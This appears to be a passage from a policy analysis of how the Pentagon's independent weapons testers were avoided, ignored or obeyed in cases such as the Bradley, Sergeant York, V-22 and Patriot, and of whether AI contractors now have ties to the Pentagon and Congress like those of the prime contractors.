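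Congress asked GAO to check the Army's results. GAO's *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing* concluded that the first round of tests did not realistically show how vulnerable the Bradley was or how many soldiers would die in it. The Army had collected too little information, reported nothing about expected casualties, and set up the tests in ways that made the vehicle look safer. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) reports that a second round began in March 1986, but the Army suspended it over a disagreement with the Defense Department.

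Congress responded with the live-fire testing law. Before a vehicle enters full production, the law requires realistic tests of how well it protects its crew while carrying its normal load of fuel and explosives. The secretary can waive these tests for a weapon by certifying to Congress, early in development, that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical." A National Academies committee that reviewed the law in 1993 thought this waiver made it workable. The committee also said Congress had acted because it believed the services were reluctant to test their own weapons fully.

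The tests led to changes in the vehicle. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists added armor, liners inside the turret to protect the crew from flying debris, and changes to fuel and ammunition storage. Thomas Donnelly of the American Enterprise Institute criticizes the tests in his Washington Examiner essay *They Only Say No*. He argues that the result was never in doubt because the testers used weapons designed to destroy much heavier tanks, and adds that Bradleys did very well in the 1991 Gulf War.

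Donnelly is right that any vehicle will burn if the weapon is big enough. But the tests could show what happens to the people inside after a hit, which depends on where the ammunition is and how the walls react. Many of the Bradleys in the Gulf already had the improvements, so their success there is poor evidence against the testing. Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, reminded the Senate that Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during that war, had said independent testing had "saved more lives" than perhaps any other initiative. Nobody seems to have published a count that would support the claim.

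The Bradley's manufacturer played little visible part in this. The Army wanted the vehicle and feared that Congress might cancel it, so the Army had a strong motive to avoid a bad test result even without prompting from a company.

### Sergeant York

The Sergeant York was a radar-guided gun meant to protect frontline troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion and to field the first within six and a half years. To save time, it combined and shortened the early tests, and it let only a few officials monitor development. Its contract with Ford Aerospace included options to buy more guns at fixed prices on fixed dates, regardless of test results. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) found that the favorable prices pushed officials to keep buying despite known faults.

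In September 1984 Weinberger held back further production until the gun had been through more realistic tests, which cost $54 million. The gun did fairly well against its contract, meeting 141 of 163 specifications, but much worse in simulated combat. The Army still judged it significantly better than the weapon it was meant to replace. Krings called it only a marginal improvement, ineffective at air defense and too often out of order.

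Weinberger accepted Krings's view over the Army's and canceled the program on August 27, 1985. By then the Army had received 64 guns and $1.8 billion had been spent, according to Time. Senior Army officials had argued against an abrupt halt five days earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986).

This is the clearest case of a test report ending a weapon, although Weinberger also had political reasons to act. Congress had made further funding conditional on his certifying that the gun met its specifications, and members wanted him to find cuts to reduce the deficit. Without this pressure from Congress, the same report might have had less influence.

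### The V-22

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Starting in 1989, Cheney tried to end the program, but Congress kept funding it. The Marine Corps badly wanted the aircraft, and its makers, Bell and Boeing, had suppliers in more than 40 states. The program eventually cost more than $50 billion.

DOT&E had some influence early on. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), DOT&E and others were worried about the powerful downward wind from the V-22's rotors, and the program moved tests of this from 1999 to 1997. But the program cut its planned tests of fast descents from 103 flight conditions to 49 to save time and money, and flew only 33. On April 8, 2000, a V-22 taking part in operational tests descended too fast while slowing to land at Marana, Arizona. One rotor lost lift, the aircraft rolled over, and all 19 Marines aboard died.

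That autumn, the Navy's testers nevertheless judged the V-22 effective and suitable for operations from land. In November Philip Coyle, then director of DOT&E, agreed that it was effective but found it unsuitable because it broke down too often and needed too much maintenance. The Navy was still considering full-rate production when another V-22 crashed in North Carolina on December 11 after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, killing four more Marines.

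Defense Secretary William Cohen appointed an outside panel, which recommended keeping the aircraft but building it slowly while engineers redesigned the hydraulic lines and corrected the software. The V-22 did not fly again until May 2002. It passed a second round of operational tests in 2005, and the Pentagon approved full production that September. V-22 crashes had killed more than 60 people by the end of 2023, though most of the later accidents had other causes.

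Coyle's report gave the panel a list of problems to fix, but we can't know whether it would have stopped production without the second crash. The cut in descent tests is more worrying for safety than the argument over his report, because testers can't report a danger that the program never examined.

### Patriot

By 2003, the Army had spent well over $10 billion on Patriot, an air defense system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects, and in automatic mode the system can fire unless an operator stops it. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile and killed the pilot.

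The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later traced the shootdowns to equipment that often failed to identify friendly aircraft, batteries that had poor contact with the rest of the air defense network, and crews the Army had trained to trust the software. That trust made some sense in the mass missile attack Patriot's designers had prepared for. But the war in Iraq involved few enemy missiles and about 41,000 allied flights, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

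John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, has written that operational tests before the deaths showed the system misclassifying what it tracked. The Army did not correct this in its software upgrades or teach the crews about it. After the deaths, it changed both the software and the training, though Hawley doubted that the training had improved enough.

The Army seems to have treated the Patriot fault as a minor defect in a system it valued for shooting down missiles. No investigation found that Raytheon, the main contractor, had asked the Army to leave it unfixed. This may be the most relevant case for military AI, because the operators were formally in control and still deferred to the machine.

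### The IVAS headset

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is an augmented-reality headset that lays maps, night vision and other data over a soldier's view. Toh and Ayoub note that the latest prototypes use AI to detect and classify objects. IVAS used both fast routes at once. Microsoft began developing it in 2018 under an Other Transaction agreement, and the Army ran the program through the middle tier.

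In April 2022, the inspector general found that the Army had surveyed soldiers repeatedly as the headset's design changed but had never decided how much approval was enough. The Army therefore risked spending up to $22 billion on headsets that soldiers might not want to use. Operational tests soon afterward showed that the risk was real. DOT&E reported that most of the soldiers had at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea or eyestrain. On a live-fire range, they also hit fewer targets, and hit them more slowly, than with their existing equipment.

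Congress acted on these findings. For fiscal 2023 the Army asked for about $400 million to buy more headsets, but Congress instead gave it $40 million to improve the design. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, according to Toh and Ayoub, and the Army later transferred the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons.

### Avoided, ignored or obeyed

Testing can fail to protect soldiers in two ways. The Pentagon avoids testing when it buys or fields a weapon before a realistic trial that the weapon could fail. It ignores testing when the trial reveals a serious fault and it goes ahead without a fix. It obeys when the finding leads it to cancel, delay or redesign the weapon. One program can do all three at different times:

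| Weapon | Before the finding | After the finding | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley | Avoided at first | Obeyed, with a redesign | Congress, then the Army |
| Sergeant York | Avoided into the fourth year of production | Obeyed, with cancellation | Secretary of defense |
| V-22 | Partly avoided, with fewer descent tests | Obeyed, after a second crash | Secretary and outside panel |
| Patriot | Tested | Ignored until three people died | Army |
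| IVAS | Tested without a pass mark | Obeyed, with purchases cut | Congress |
| M1A2 tank | Tested | Ignored when approving production, obeyed later | Secretary of defense, then the Army |

The M1A2 tank shows how hard it can be to classify a case, because DOT&E's finding did not stop the purchase but eventually led to a safer tank. In 1993 the tank's turret sometimes moved without a command, its machine gun fired by accident and its hot surfaces burned the crew. DOT&E called it unsafe and unsuitable, but the Pentagon approved full production. The Army thought further tests unnecessary, but DOT&E got them through a letter from the secretary. The turret problem came back in 1995, and the Army had fixed it by the summer of 1996.

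A weapon that fails its tests can also be revived later. An airborne radar jammer, the ASPJ, failed its operational tests in 1992 after sixteen years and $1.5 billion, according to a Senate speech in FAS's *AN/ALQ-165 Airborne Self Protection Jammer (ASPJ)*. Officials then ended the program, as they had promised to do if it failed. After a missile shot down an American F-16 over Bosnia in 1995, the Navy began testing the jammer again. It proved effective against that type of missile, though its built-in fault detector remained unreliable.

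In nearly all of GAO's 13 case studies from 1997, it was the military service, which had a schedule to keep, that wanted less testing. The Army planned to put the Javelin antitank missile into full production before testing more than 50 design changes in the field. DOT&E insisted on an earlier test in which soldiers first carried the missiles a realistic distance. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of badly designed wiring. The Air Force wanted to postpone testing mass parachute drops from the C-17 transport plane. DOT&E forced the test, which showed that the planes' turbulence could collapse the parachutes of people jumping from aircraft behind them.

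Contractors appear in these cases mostly as owners of data. On an upgrade to the AWACS radar plane, DOT&E had military personnel learn to extract the test data so that the contractor would not handle it. On the ASPJ, the contractor reported that the fault detector had improved, and DOT&E questioned how the company had collected and interpreted the data. If testers depend on a supplier for information, the supplier can therefore influence the result without bribing or hiring anyone.

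That is modest evidence that ties to contractors weaken safety testing. The military buyer's own impatience is enough to explain most of the documented disputes. Few of them would count as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires proof that the industry acted to bring about the change.

### Why scandals do not give a rate

We know about the Sergeant York and the V-22 because something went dramatically wrong, so we can't use such cases to estimate how often the Pentagon overrides its testers. For that we would need to know every program in which testers reported a serious fault, and the share of those in which the Pentagon bought the weapon without fixing it. Suppose reporters uncover ten overridden findings. The override rate would be at least 50 percent if testers reported 20 serious faults in those years, but could be as low as 2.5 percent if they reported 400. A list of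 scandals also leaves out faults that nobody tested for, and weapons that engineers repaired early because they knew a hard test was coming.

There are some systematic numbers, though none follows each finding through to a decision:

- In five of GAO's 13 cases from 1997, DOT&E and the service drew different conclusions from the tests. Three of the 13 weapons went into full production despite an unfavorable report: the M1A2, the C-17 and the radar plane Joint STARS, which had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria.
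- GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) covered 454 programs that DOT&E oversaw in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Service officials named 42, or about 9 percent, that had had a significant dispute with the office.
- Over the same five years DOT&E approved 620 test plans and rejected 14.
- In fiscal 2015, 66 programs went through 75 operational tests, and DOT&E listed 48 programs with significant problems in early testing.

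GAO did not choose the 13 cases at random, so three out of 13 is not an estimate of how often the Pentagon overrides DOT&E. The 9 percent figure comes from a better sample, but it measures disputes rather than faults. A low figure could mean that the services usually accept what the testers want, or that the testers usually don't ask for much. GAO's closer look at ten of the worst disputes supports the first explanation. It found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten, and that most were resolved, or were likely to be, in DOT&E's favor.

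Those disputes were mainly about how to test. Winning them does not mean that anyone fixes the problems the tests reveal, and DOT&E has reported that operational tests keep finding problems that earlier tests had already found. There is fairly good evidence that the office made tests more realistic, but it is still unknown how often its findings changed what the Pentagon bought.

### The case against DOT&E

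Donnelly thinks the office's only purpose is to say no. It isn't responsible for getting weapons to soldiers, so it doesn't suffer the consequences of delaying them. He also says it duplicates work, quoting General Raymond Odierno, a former Army chief of staff, who complained that the Pentagon repeated tests companies had already done. He argues that engineers learn more from controlled tests than from the deliberate confusion of a simulated battle.

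Such complaints have come up regularly. In 1993 an advisory panel of government and private-sector experts concluded that DOT&E demanded too much oversight and reporting, and kept contractors out of tests where the services wanted them. Two years later a House committee recommended repealing the office's legal basis. The Senate unanimously opposed this, but the proposal survived in negotiations between the two chambers until Pryor, Roth and others objected publicly. In 2014 the House voted to require the director to guard against unnecessary cost and delay. Hegseth's 2025 order to cut the office also referred to redundant work.

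POGO blames the defense industry for these attacks. Companies have a motive, since they can lose a contract over a failed test, but POGO offers little direct evidence that they started any particular attack. Service officials and committee members had complaints of their own.

Critics have a weak case on cost. DOT&E examined 78 programs in 2011 and found that operational testing added about 1 percent to the average program's total cost. An independent assessment commissioned that year by the Pentagon's acquisition chief found no significant evidence that testers typically drove up costs or caused delays. GAO's 2015 review found much the same, except in three disputes. In one, the Navy opposed DOT&E's plan to put a new destroyer's radar and combat system on an unmanned ship and fire missiles at it from close range, which would be too dangerous with a crew aboard. The plan would cost an extra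 $320 million to $470 million, though the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment.

GAO has argued for independent testing for decades, so it is not a neutral judge here. The 1 percent figure also leaves out what soldiers lose by waiting for a useful weapon. But postponing a test can also cause harmful delay. The Navy wanted to postpone a test that sets off explosives near a carrier, and to run it on the next ship instead of the *Gerald R. Ford*. Testing the *Ford* would delay its deployment by one to six months, while waiting for the next carrier would delay finding any weaknesses by five to seven years. The Navy finally ran the test on the *Ford* in 2021, before its first full deployment.

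The complaint that independent tests duplicate contractors' tests has some merit when the contractor's test was realistic and the government can see all the data. Often, though, the two sides test different things. The Sergeant York met most of its specifications but failed at its job. The Navy first proposed to test its P-8A patrol plane, a $35 billion program, on whether it could fly a set distance with a set load. DOT&E insisted on testing whether it could hunt submarines, and found it ineffective at searching wide areas for them.

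The critics have a stronger case about timing. Krings admitted that a fully realistic test has to wait until a weapon is nearly finished, when the Pentagon has already invested a lot of money in it. The usual remedy is to involve testers earlier, which GAO recommended again in December 2025. But a tester who spends years on a program's planning team gets to know its managers, shares their deadlines and may have helped make the choices he later has to judge. In 1997, GAO listed membership in these teams among the trends that could weaken DOT&E's independence.

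## Do AI companies have the same ties to the Pentagon?

Most of the contractors in those disputes had been selling tanks, missiles or aircraft to the Pentagon for decades, but the companies that sell it AI are newer to the business. Palantir and Anduril, the best-known defense-tech companies, built their businesses on government work, while AI labs such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell mostly to civilian customers. Lessons from the older contractors apply to military AI only if these companies also exchange money, votes and support with the Pentagon and the congressional committees, or have some other way of getting the same protection.

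### Contracts, lobbying and campaign money

The primes are still far larger. Toh and Ayoub give the revenue and lobbying figures in this table, and the last column follows from them:

| Company | Defense contract revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
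| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |

For each dollar of defense sales, Palantir spends about thirty times as much on lobbying as Lockheed Martin. Part of the gap comes from size, since even a company with small sales needs a Washington office. Palantir also lobbies on other subjects, including AI regulation. But both newcomers are probably spending with a much bigger market in mind.

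The growth of Palantir and Anduril gives some reason to expect AI companies to rival the largest defense contractors. Palantir's defense revenue was $15 million in 2011, and Anduril's was $27 million in 2019. In a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's grew by 54 percent and Anduril's by 143 percent. Even at 54 percent a year, Palantir would need about ten years to reach Lockheed Martin's current revenue, and few companies keep growing that fast once they are large.

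The best figures for a wider group of companies come from *The rise of the military-technology complex*, an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It covers nine AI firms that had recently won awards from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, or owned a sizable stake in a company that had. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for the nine in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, contributions from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60 percent.

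These figures show that the companies now use the same channels as the primes, on a smaller scale. They can't show that the money won any contracts, because the analysis covered only nine companies that had already won them and excluded any that lobbied just as hard and got nothing. Contributions also rose between a midterm year and a presidential one, when Americans tend to give more to politicians generally, and an engineer at a large technology company may be giving for reasons unrelated to weapons.

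The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that Palantir's yearly lobbying bill grew from a little over $1 million in 2016 to almost $5.8 million in 2024. It even outspent Northrop Grumman in the final quarter of 2023. The 2025 figure shows that Palantir then cut its lobbying by about a quarter in the first year of Trump's second term. It may have needed lobbyists less once it had friends in the administration, though a single year's fall could have many causes.

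### People who have worked on both sides

In September 2025 the Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, as under secretary of the Army, a job in which he oversees business operations and acquisition strategy. Obadal said he would stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances and forfeit his remaining stock in the company. This addresses the most obvious conflict, but a rule that sped up all drone purchases would also help Anduril, and recusals rarely cover policies that broad.

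Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, cofounded and ran Cerberus, a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. He pledged to divest his stake in the firm. His post matters more for safety than most because the deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon.

The head of CDAO, Cameron Stanley, came from Amazon Web Services, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. Amazon is one of four companies on a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In March 2026 Stanley presented Palantir's Maven system at the company's showcase and said that it was in use across the department. His office also writes the guidance on how to test such systems. Nothing suggests that the office was lenient with Maven, but an official who has praised a product at its maker's event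 would find it hard to report later that it doesn't work.

Other executives advise the military part-time. In 2025 the Army made four of them lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI executive who had moved to Thinking Machines Lab. The Army says they have no part in its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub think the officers' advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' products.

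Officials have also moved from government to AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. In November 2026, the company hired Dan Driscoll as "senior counselor for national security modernization," two months after he resigned as Army secretary. As secretary, he had pushed the Army toward commercial software and cheap drones. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Driscoll will advise OpenAI's public and private partners on using AI for national security.

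OpenAI's hiring of Driscoll looks like a textbook case of the revolving door, except that he reportedly left after clashing with Hegseth and so may have little influence with the people now running the Pentagon. As a former senior official, he is also barred from lobbying his old agency for a year, though he can still tell OpenAI how the Army makes decisions and whom to ask. He favored commercial technology well before OpenAI hired him, so we can't tell from his record whether the hope of such a job influenced him.

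People also move from Congress to these companies. *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026) maps links between the two armed services committees and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years* names former lawmakers and staff who went to the new companies. Mike Gallagher, a former member of the House committee, became a Palantir executive, and Jeff Miller, a former staff member, lobbies for the company. Christian Brose, who ran the Senate committee's Republican staff, is Anduril's chief strategy officer.

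Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House committee, lobbies for Saronic, which makes unmanned boats. In 2026 he also joined a national commission that advises Congress on the future of the Navy, including whether it should use more unmanned vessels.

The 31 people include lobbyists for older weapons makers, and the list covers only those who joined the industry, so we can't use it to work out what share of departing members and staff did. The list is good evidence that Palantir and Anduril recruit from the committees, but it provides no evidence that they do so more than the prime contractors.

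Some members of Congress also have a personal stake in the companies. In 2026 seven members of the armed services committees broke the law on disclosing stock trades, generally by reporting them late. The husband of one House committee member had bought between $100,000 and $250,000 of stock in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. His shares became SpaceX shares when the two companies merged. Adams, studying the 1970s, concentrated on what contractors gave to politicians, but a legislator who owns shares gains from a company's success even if the company gives her nothing.

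The moves most relevant to safety scrutiny are those between Palantir and CDAO, which were traced by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies. Greg Little, one of the first officials to run CDAO, joined Palantir in August 2023. David Spirk, the Pentagon's former chief data officer, who helped create CDAO, had joined the year before. Trevor Austin, a former Palantir engineer, was CDAO's acting chief technology officer by early 2025. Joseph Larson worked on AI policy at Palantir before becoming deputy chief of Project Maven. He then went to Anduril, came back to run Maven and serve as a deputy chief of CDAO, and returned to Anduril in 2024 as a senior vice president.

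The group named six such people, and one of them said he had been a contractor at CDAO rather than an employee. Nobody has published the number of CDAO staff who left for other employers, so we can't say whether six is a lot. The moves could also be innocent, since few people understand both military data and modern software, and Palantir and CDAO both need them. But hiring from the same small pool is also one of Kwak's conditions for cultural capture. If the officials who judge a product and the people who build it have had the same jobs, they are likely to see its faults the same way.

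An AI tester has more possible employers than a fighter specialist. If he offends Palantir, he can still work for a bank, a hospital or one of the labs. But a job at a fast-growing company often comes with stock, which can be worth far more than Darleen Druyun's $250,000 salary at Boeing. For the concealment condition, this means that he depends less on any one employer, but the largest possible reward for silence is higher.

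### Factories and elections

Anduril, which is based in California, has begun to spread its work around the country. It has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced plans for Ohio and Rhode Island. Toh and Ayoub suggest it may be copying the primes, which protected their weapons this way.

Anduril's sites in Mississippi and Rhode Island are in the home states of Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The iron triangle theory would predict this, but there are ordinary business reasons for both sites. Anduril entered Mississippi by buying a rocket motor maker already based there, and Rhode Island, where it plans to build underwater vehicles, has a long-established submarine industry. Anduril's work is also spread across only a handful of states, compared with more than 40 for the F-35.

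AI labs have hardly any jobs or subcontracts to spread across states. Their engineers work in a few large cities, and the Army may use a lab's model in Texas without the lab employing anyone there. A senator who wanted to cancel the Army's contract with a lab would not face objections from machine shops in her state.

The AI industry puts pressure on legislators in a different way, by spending on elections. In August 2025, a group of investors and companies created Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates "looking to slow down AI deployment." A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown and Representative Katie Porter, who both wanted stricter rules for that industry and lost their races.

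The super PAC Leading the Future is mainly about civilian regulation, and its backers would presumably have created it even if the Pentagon had never bought any AI. But several of them also have money in defense. Joe Lonsdale cofounded Palantir, and he and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen were early investors in Anduril. Another backer, Greg Brockman, cofounded OpenAI. A member of Congress who wants strict testing of military AI will often also want strict rules for chatbots, and she may avoid both fights if she expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The super PAC therefore gives her a reason to keep quiet about AI as a whole, unlike local jobs, which give legislators a reason to defend a particular weapon.

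### Contractors as advisers

Contractors already held seats on federal advisory committees in the 1970s, when Adams counted them. AI executives have advised the government at a higher level than most of the companies he studied. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021. Critics objected that Schmidt was investing in AI startups through his venture capital firm while he pushed for the military to spend more on AI and adopt it faster.

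Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which helped write the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI in 2019. That year he recommended wider use of Other Transaction agreements. So an adviser with money in the industry helped add a soft check on military AI and helped weaken other checks.

The Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary and his deputy on strategy, got 15 new members in the summer of 2026. They include Andreessen, whose firm has invested in Anduril, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI, and Theo Wold, a senior counselor at Palantir. Blake Masters, who invests in technology startups and once worked for the Palantir cofounder Peter Thiel, is also a member. Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* counts at least eight members with close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments. The headline overstates the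 industry ties a little, because one of the eight is a lobbyist for Saudi Arabia.

The board had members with ties to defense contractors long before AI companies took an interest in it. In 2003, nine of its 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over the previous two years. That share is lower than the recent one, but the two counts define ties differently. The clearer change is that venture capitalists and people from software companies now hold seats that used to go to people connected with the prime contractors.

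Project Meridian gives two contractors a larger role. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth asked Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and former House speaker Newt Gingrich to direct this study of the technology the military will need in future wars. It covers AI, autonomy and robotics, among other fields, and its findings are due by January 28, 2027 (Stanciuc, *Project Meridian*, 2026). The directors are to identify weapons and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. Musk and Luckey, whose companies sell weapons to the Pentagon, will therefore have a say in how it tests them.

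Two days later, Politico reported that nine current and former officials saw a conflict of interest, according to Raw Story's *'Decay and oligarchy'* (2026). The officials warned that Musk and Luckey, whose companies already hold billions of dollars in Pentagon contracts, could steer more business to themselves. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, also point out that SpaceX and Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, notes that the order creating the study is only four paragraphs long and that the Pentagon has given few other details.

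Hegseth says the study "is not about developing new strategies or new policies," and he needs advice from people who understand the technology, most of whom work in industry. The department has promised a public report with a classified annex, so outsiders can then check at least part of the advice against what SpaceX and Anduril sell. There is a clear motive and opportunity for self-dealing, but there will be no recommendation to judge until January.

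### Customers the labs could do without

Losing the Pentagon as a customer would be a disaster for Lockheed Martin but only an embarrassment for most AI labs. The labs' 2025 agreements with the Pentagon were worth up to $200 million each, which is less than a day's revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Lauren Dailey, who worked on contracts for the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, said in 2021 that in a place like Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer."

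Having other customers makes an AI company less dependent on the Pentagon, which weakens one link in the triangle but may strengthen another. A lab can turn down terms it dislikes, as Anthropic did in 2026 in its dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and it has a civilian reputation to protect. But it can also refuse to give testers its data, and the Pentagon has less leverage over it. Laffont and Tirole's point about indispensable suppliers applies here. If only a few companies make the best models and each has plenty of other customers, the Pentagon may have to accept whatever access they offer.

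Palantir and Anduril are closer to the primes in this respect, especially Anduril, which depends on governments for most of its sales. SpaceX is harder to place because it is a large defense contractor with a big civilian satellite business, and since February 2026 it has also owned an AI lab, xAI.

### Employees who object

The head of the auto workers' union helped Rockwell lobby to save the B-1 bomber. AI companies can't count on such help from their staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed an open letter. It urged their companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Some OpenAI employees are also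 backing Guardrails Alliance, a political action committee that wants stronger regulation of AI.

Dissent like this is a source of information that critics of the prime contractors mostly lacked. An engineer who knows that a model fails at a task, and who dislikes how the Army is using it, has a motive to say so.

So far, employee protest seems to have affected which company does the work more than whether the work gets done. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Anthropic carried on with Maven after Google left, and it is now a permanent program. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025, and in the spring of 2026 Google and OpenAI both agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The employees who object most strongly may also resign, which leaves fewer people to object next time. One former Google employee told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she had done so.

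### Investors as a fourth party

The classic triangle does not include the people who finance the contractors, but in military AI they are hard to leave out. Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to the data company PitchBook. The growth is undisputed, but the totals depend heavily on what counts as defense. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024) cites one newspaper's estimate of about $6 billion a year for military and aerospace companies, and another's of $33 billion for 2022 alone.

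González, in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), counts venture capital and private equity firms among the main beneficiaries of large defense contracts. Unlike Lockheed Martin, a prime contractor that makes money mostly by delivering aircraft, a venture fund makes money when the shares it holds rise in value, which can happen as soon as other investors expect the Pentagon to buy more. In early February 2026, Palantir's market value was $324 billion, more than four of the five primes, even though it earned only $903 million from defense contracts in the previous fiscal year. Palantir also has many civilian customers, but much of that value must reflect expected future sales.

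This gives investors a strong interest in policy. A directive that speeds up buying could raise Anduril's value immediately, years before anyone knows whether its weapons work in combat. A bad test result could lower it. Because a firm like Andreessen's owns stakes in several competing companies, it gains more from a rule that helps all of them than from any one contract.

Money and connections don't guarantee sales. Rebellion Defense, a startup with $150 million in venture capital and Schmidt's backing, reached a valuation of $1 billion two years after its founding. It was run by a former Pentagon official, hired lobbyists and more former Pentagon staff, and invited officers to visit. In 2023 the Pentagon turned down the AI threat-detection tool the company had bet its future on, and its chief executive resigned. The investors took the loss, which is better for taxpayers than the usual arrangement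 with a prime contractor. This is only one case, but lists of successful influence leave out cases like it.

Feinberg is not the only financier to become an official. In *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied*, Davis and Faturechi (2026) looked at George Kollitides, a private equity executive who took a top Pentagon post. Soon after he started, the Pentagon gave a $67 million deal to a consulting firm related to his own company. It then gave the firm a $281 million contract, without competition, for work with his office. Both used a contract method, often meant for prototypes, that avoids the usual disclosure rules. Kollitides left his private equity firm after the reporters began asking about his finances. The consulting firm doesn't make AI, and the timing alone doesn't prove favoritism. But the Pentagon buys much of its AI through similar agreements, and a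 similar tie would be just as hard to see there.

### Through the secretary's door

In the old triangle, a company threatened by the secretary of defense could turn to the congressional committees. AI companies have put more of their effort into the executive branch, and this has worked well for them. Hegseth set out his plan for an "AI-first" military at SpaceX's launch site in Texas, days after the company won a $739 million contract. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used to be an executive at Scale AI, which labels data for the military. The president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at a firm that invested in Reflection AI, one of the companies that agreed in the spring to supply AI for classified networks.

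At least one policy changed before it was signed. In 2026 the White House floated a plan for the government to review new AI models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, adjusted the plan before endorsing it, and the order that Trump signed was weaker. It asks companies to let the government examine their models for 30 days before release, but they can decline. Comparing a draft with the final version provides the sort of evidence that Carpenter recommends. This comparison does not prove capture, because Sacks may have thought the original was bad policy, and the order is not specifically about weapons.

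AI companies have the same kinds of political ties as the prime contractors, though weaker ones. They give money to committee members, hire committee staff, and benefit from a rule Congress made that lets a successful prototype go straight into production without another competition. But no AI product has as much support in Congress as the F-35. Congress cut most of the money to buy Microsoft's headset after soldiers became sick in tests of it.

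Influence over a secretary works faster than influence over a committee, but it probably doesn't last as long. Hegseth can change a buying rule by memorandum, and his successor can reverse it. Iron triangles are supposed to survive elections because the committees and career officials remain. The AI companies' factories, campaign money and former committee staff may eventually give them similarly lasting influence. At present, they would have less protection than Lockheed Martin if a president turned against them.

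### Are they breaking the primes' hold?

The companies say they are the cure for the iron triangle. In a 2024 manifesto, *The Defense Reformation*, Sankar blamed the mergers that followed the "Last Supper" of 1993 for cutting the military off from commercial innovation. He called for more competition, fewer rules and faster buying. In 2016, Palantir had to sue the Army to compete for a contract, under a law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before paying to develop its own. In its own manifesto, Anduril asked the Pentagon to buy technology more as private industry does.

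AI companies have a good argument about price and speed. The large prime contractors have delivered late for decades, partly because the Pentagon had no other suppliers to turn to. Anduril develops many of its products with investors' money and then tries to sell them, so it has less chance to profit from delay than a company whose costs the government reimburses. In 2024 it won a place in the Air Force's program for drones that fly alongside fighters, work that would once have gone to a prime contractor almost automatically.

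This may not lead to lasting competition. The primes invest in defense startups through their own venture arms. Saildrone and Shield AI, which make unmanned boats and drones, depend on Palantir for key parts of their technology, and Anthropic has reached military users through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Toh and Ayoub worry that the Pentagon may be replacing one concentrated industry with another.

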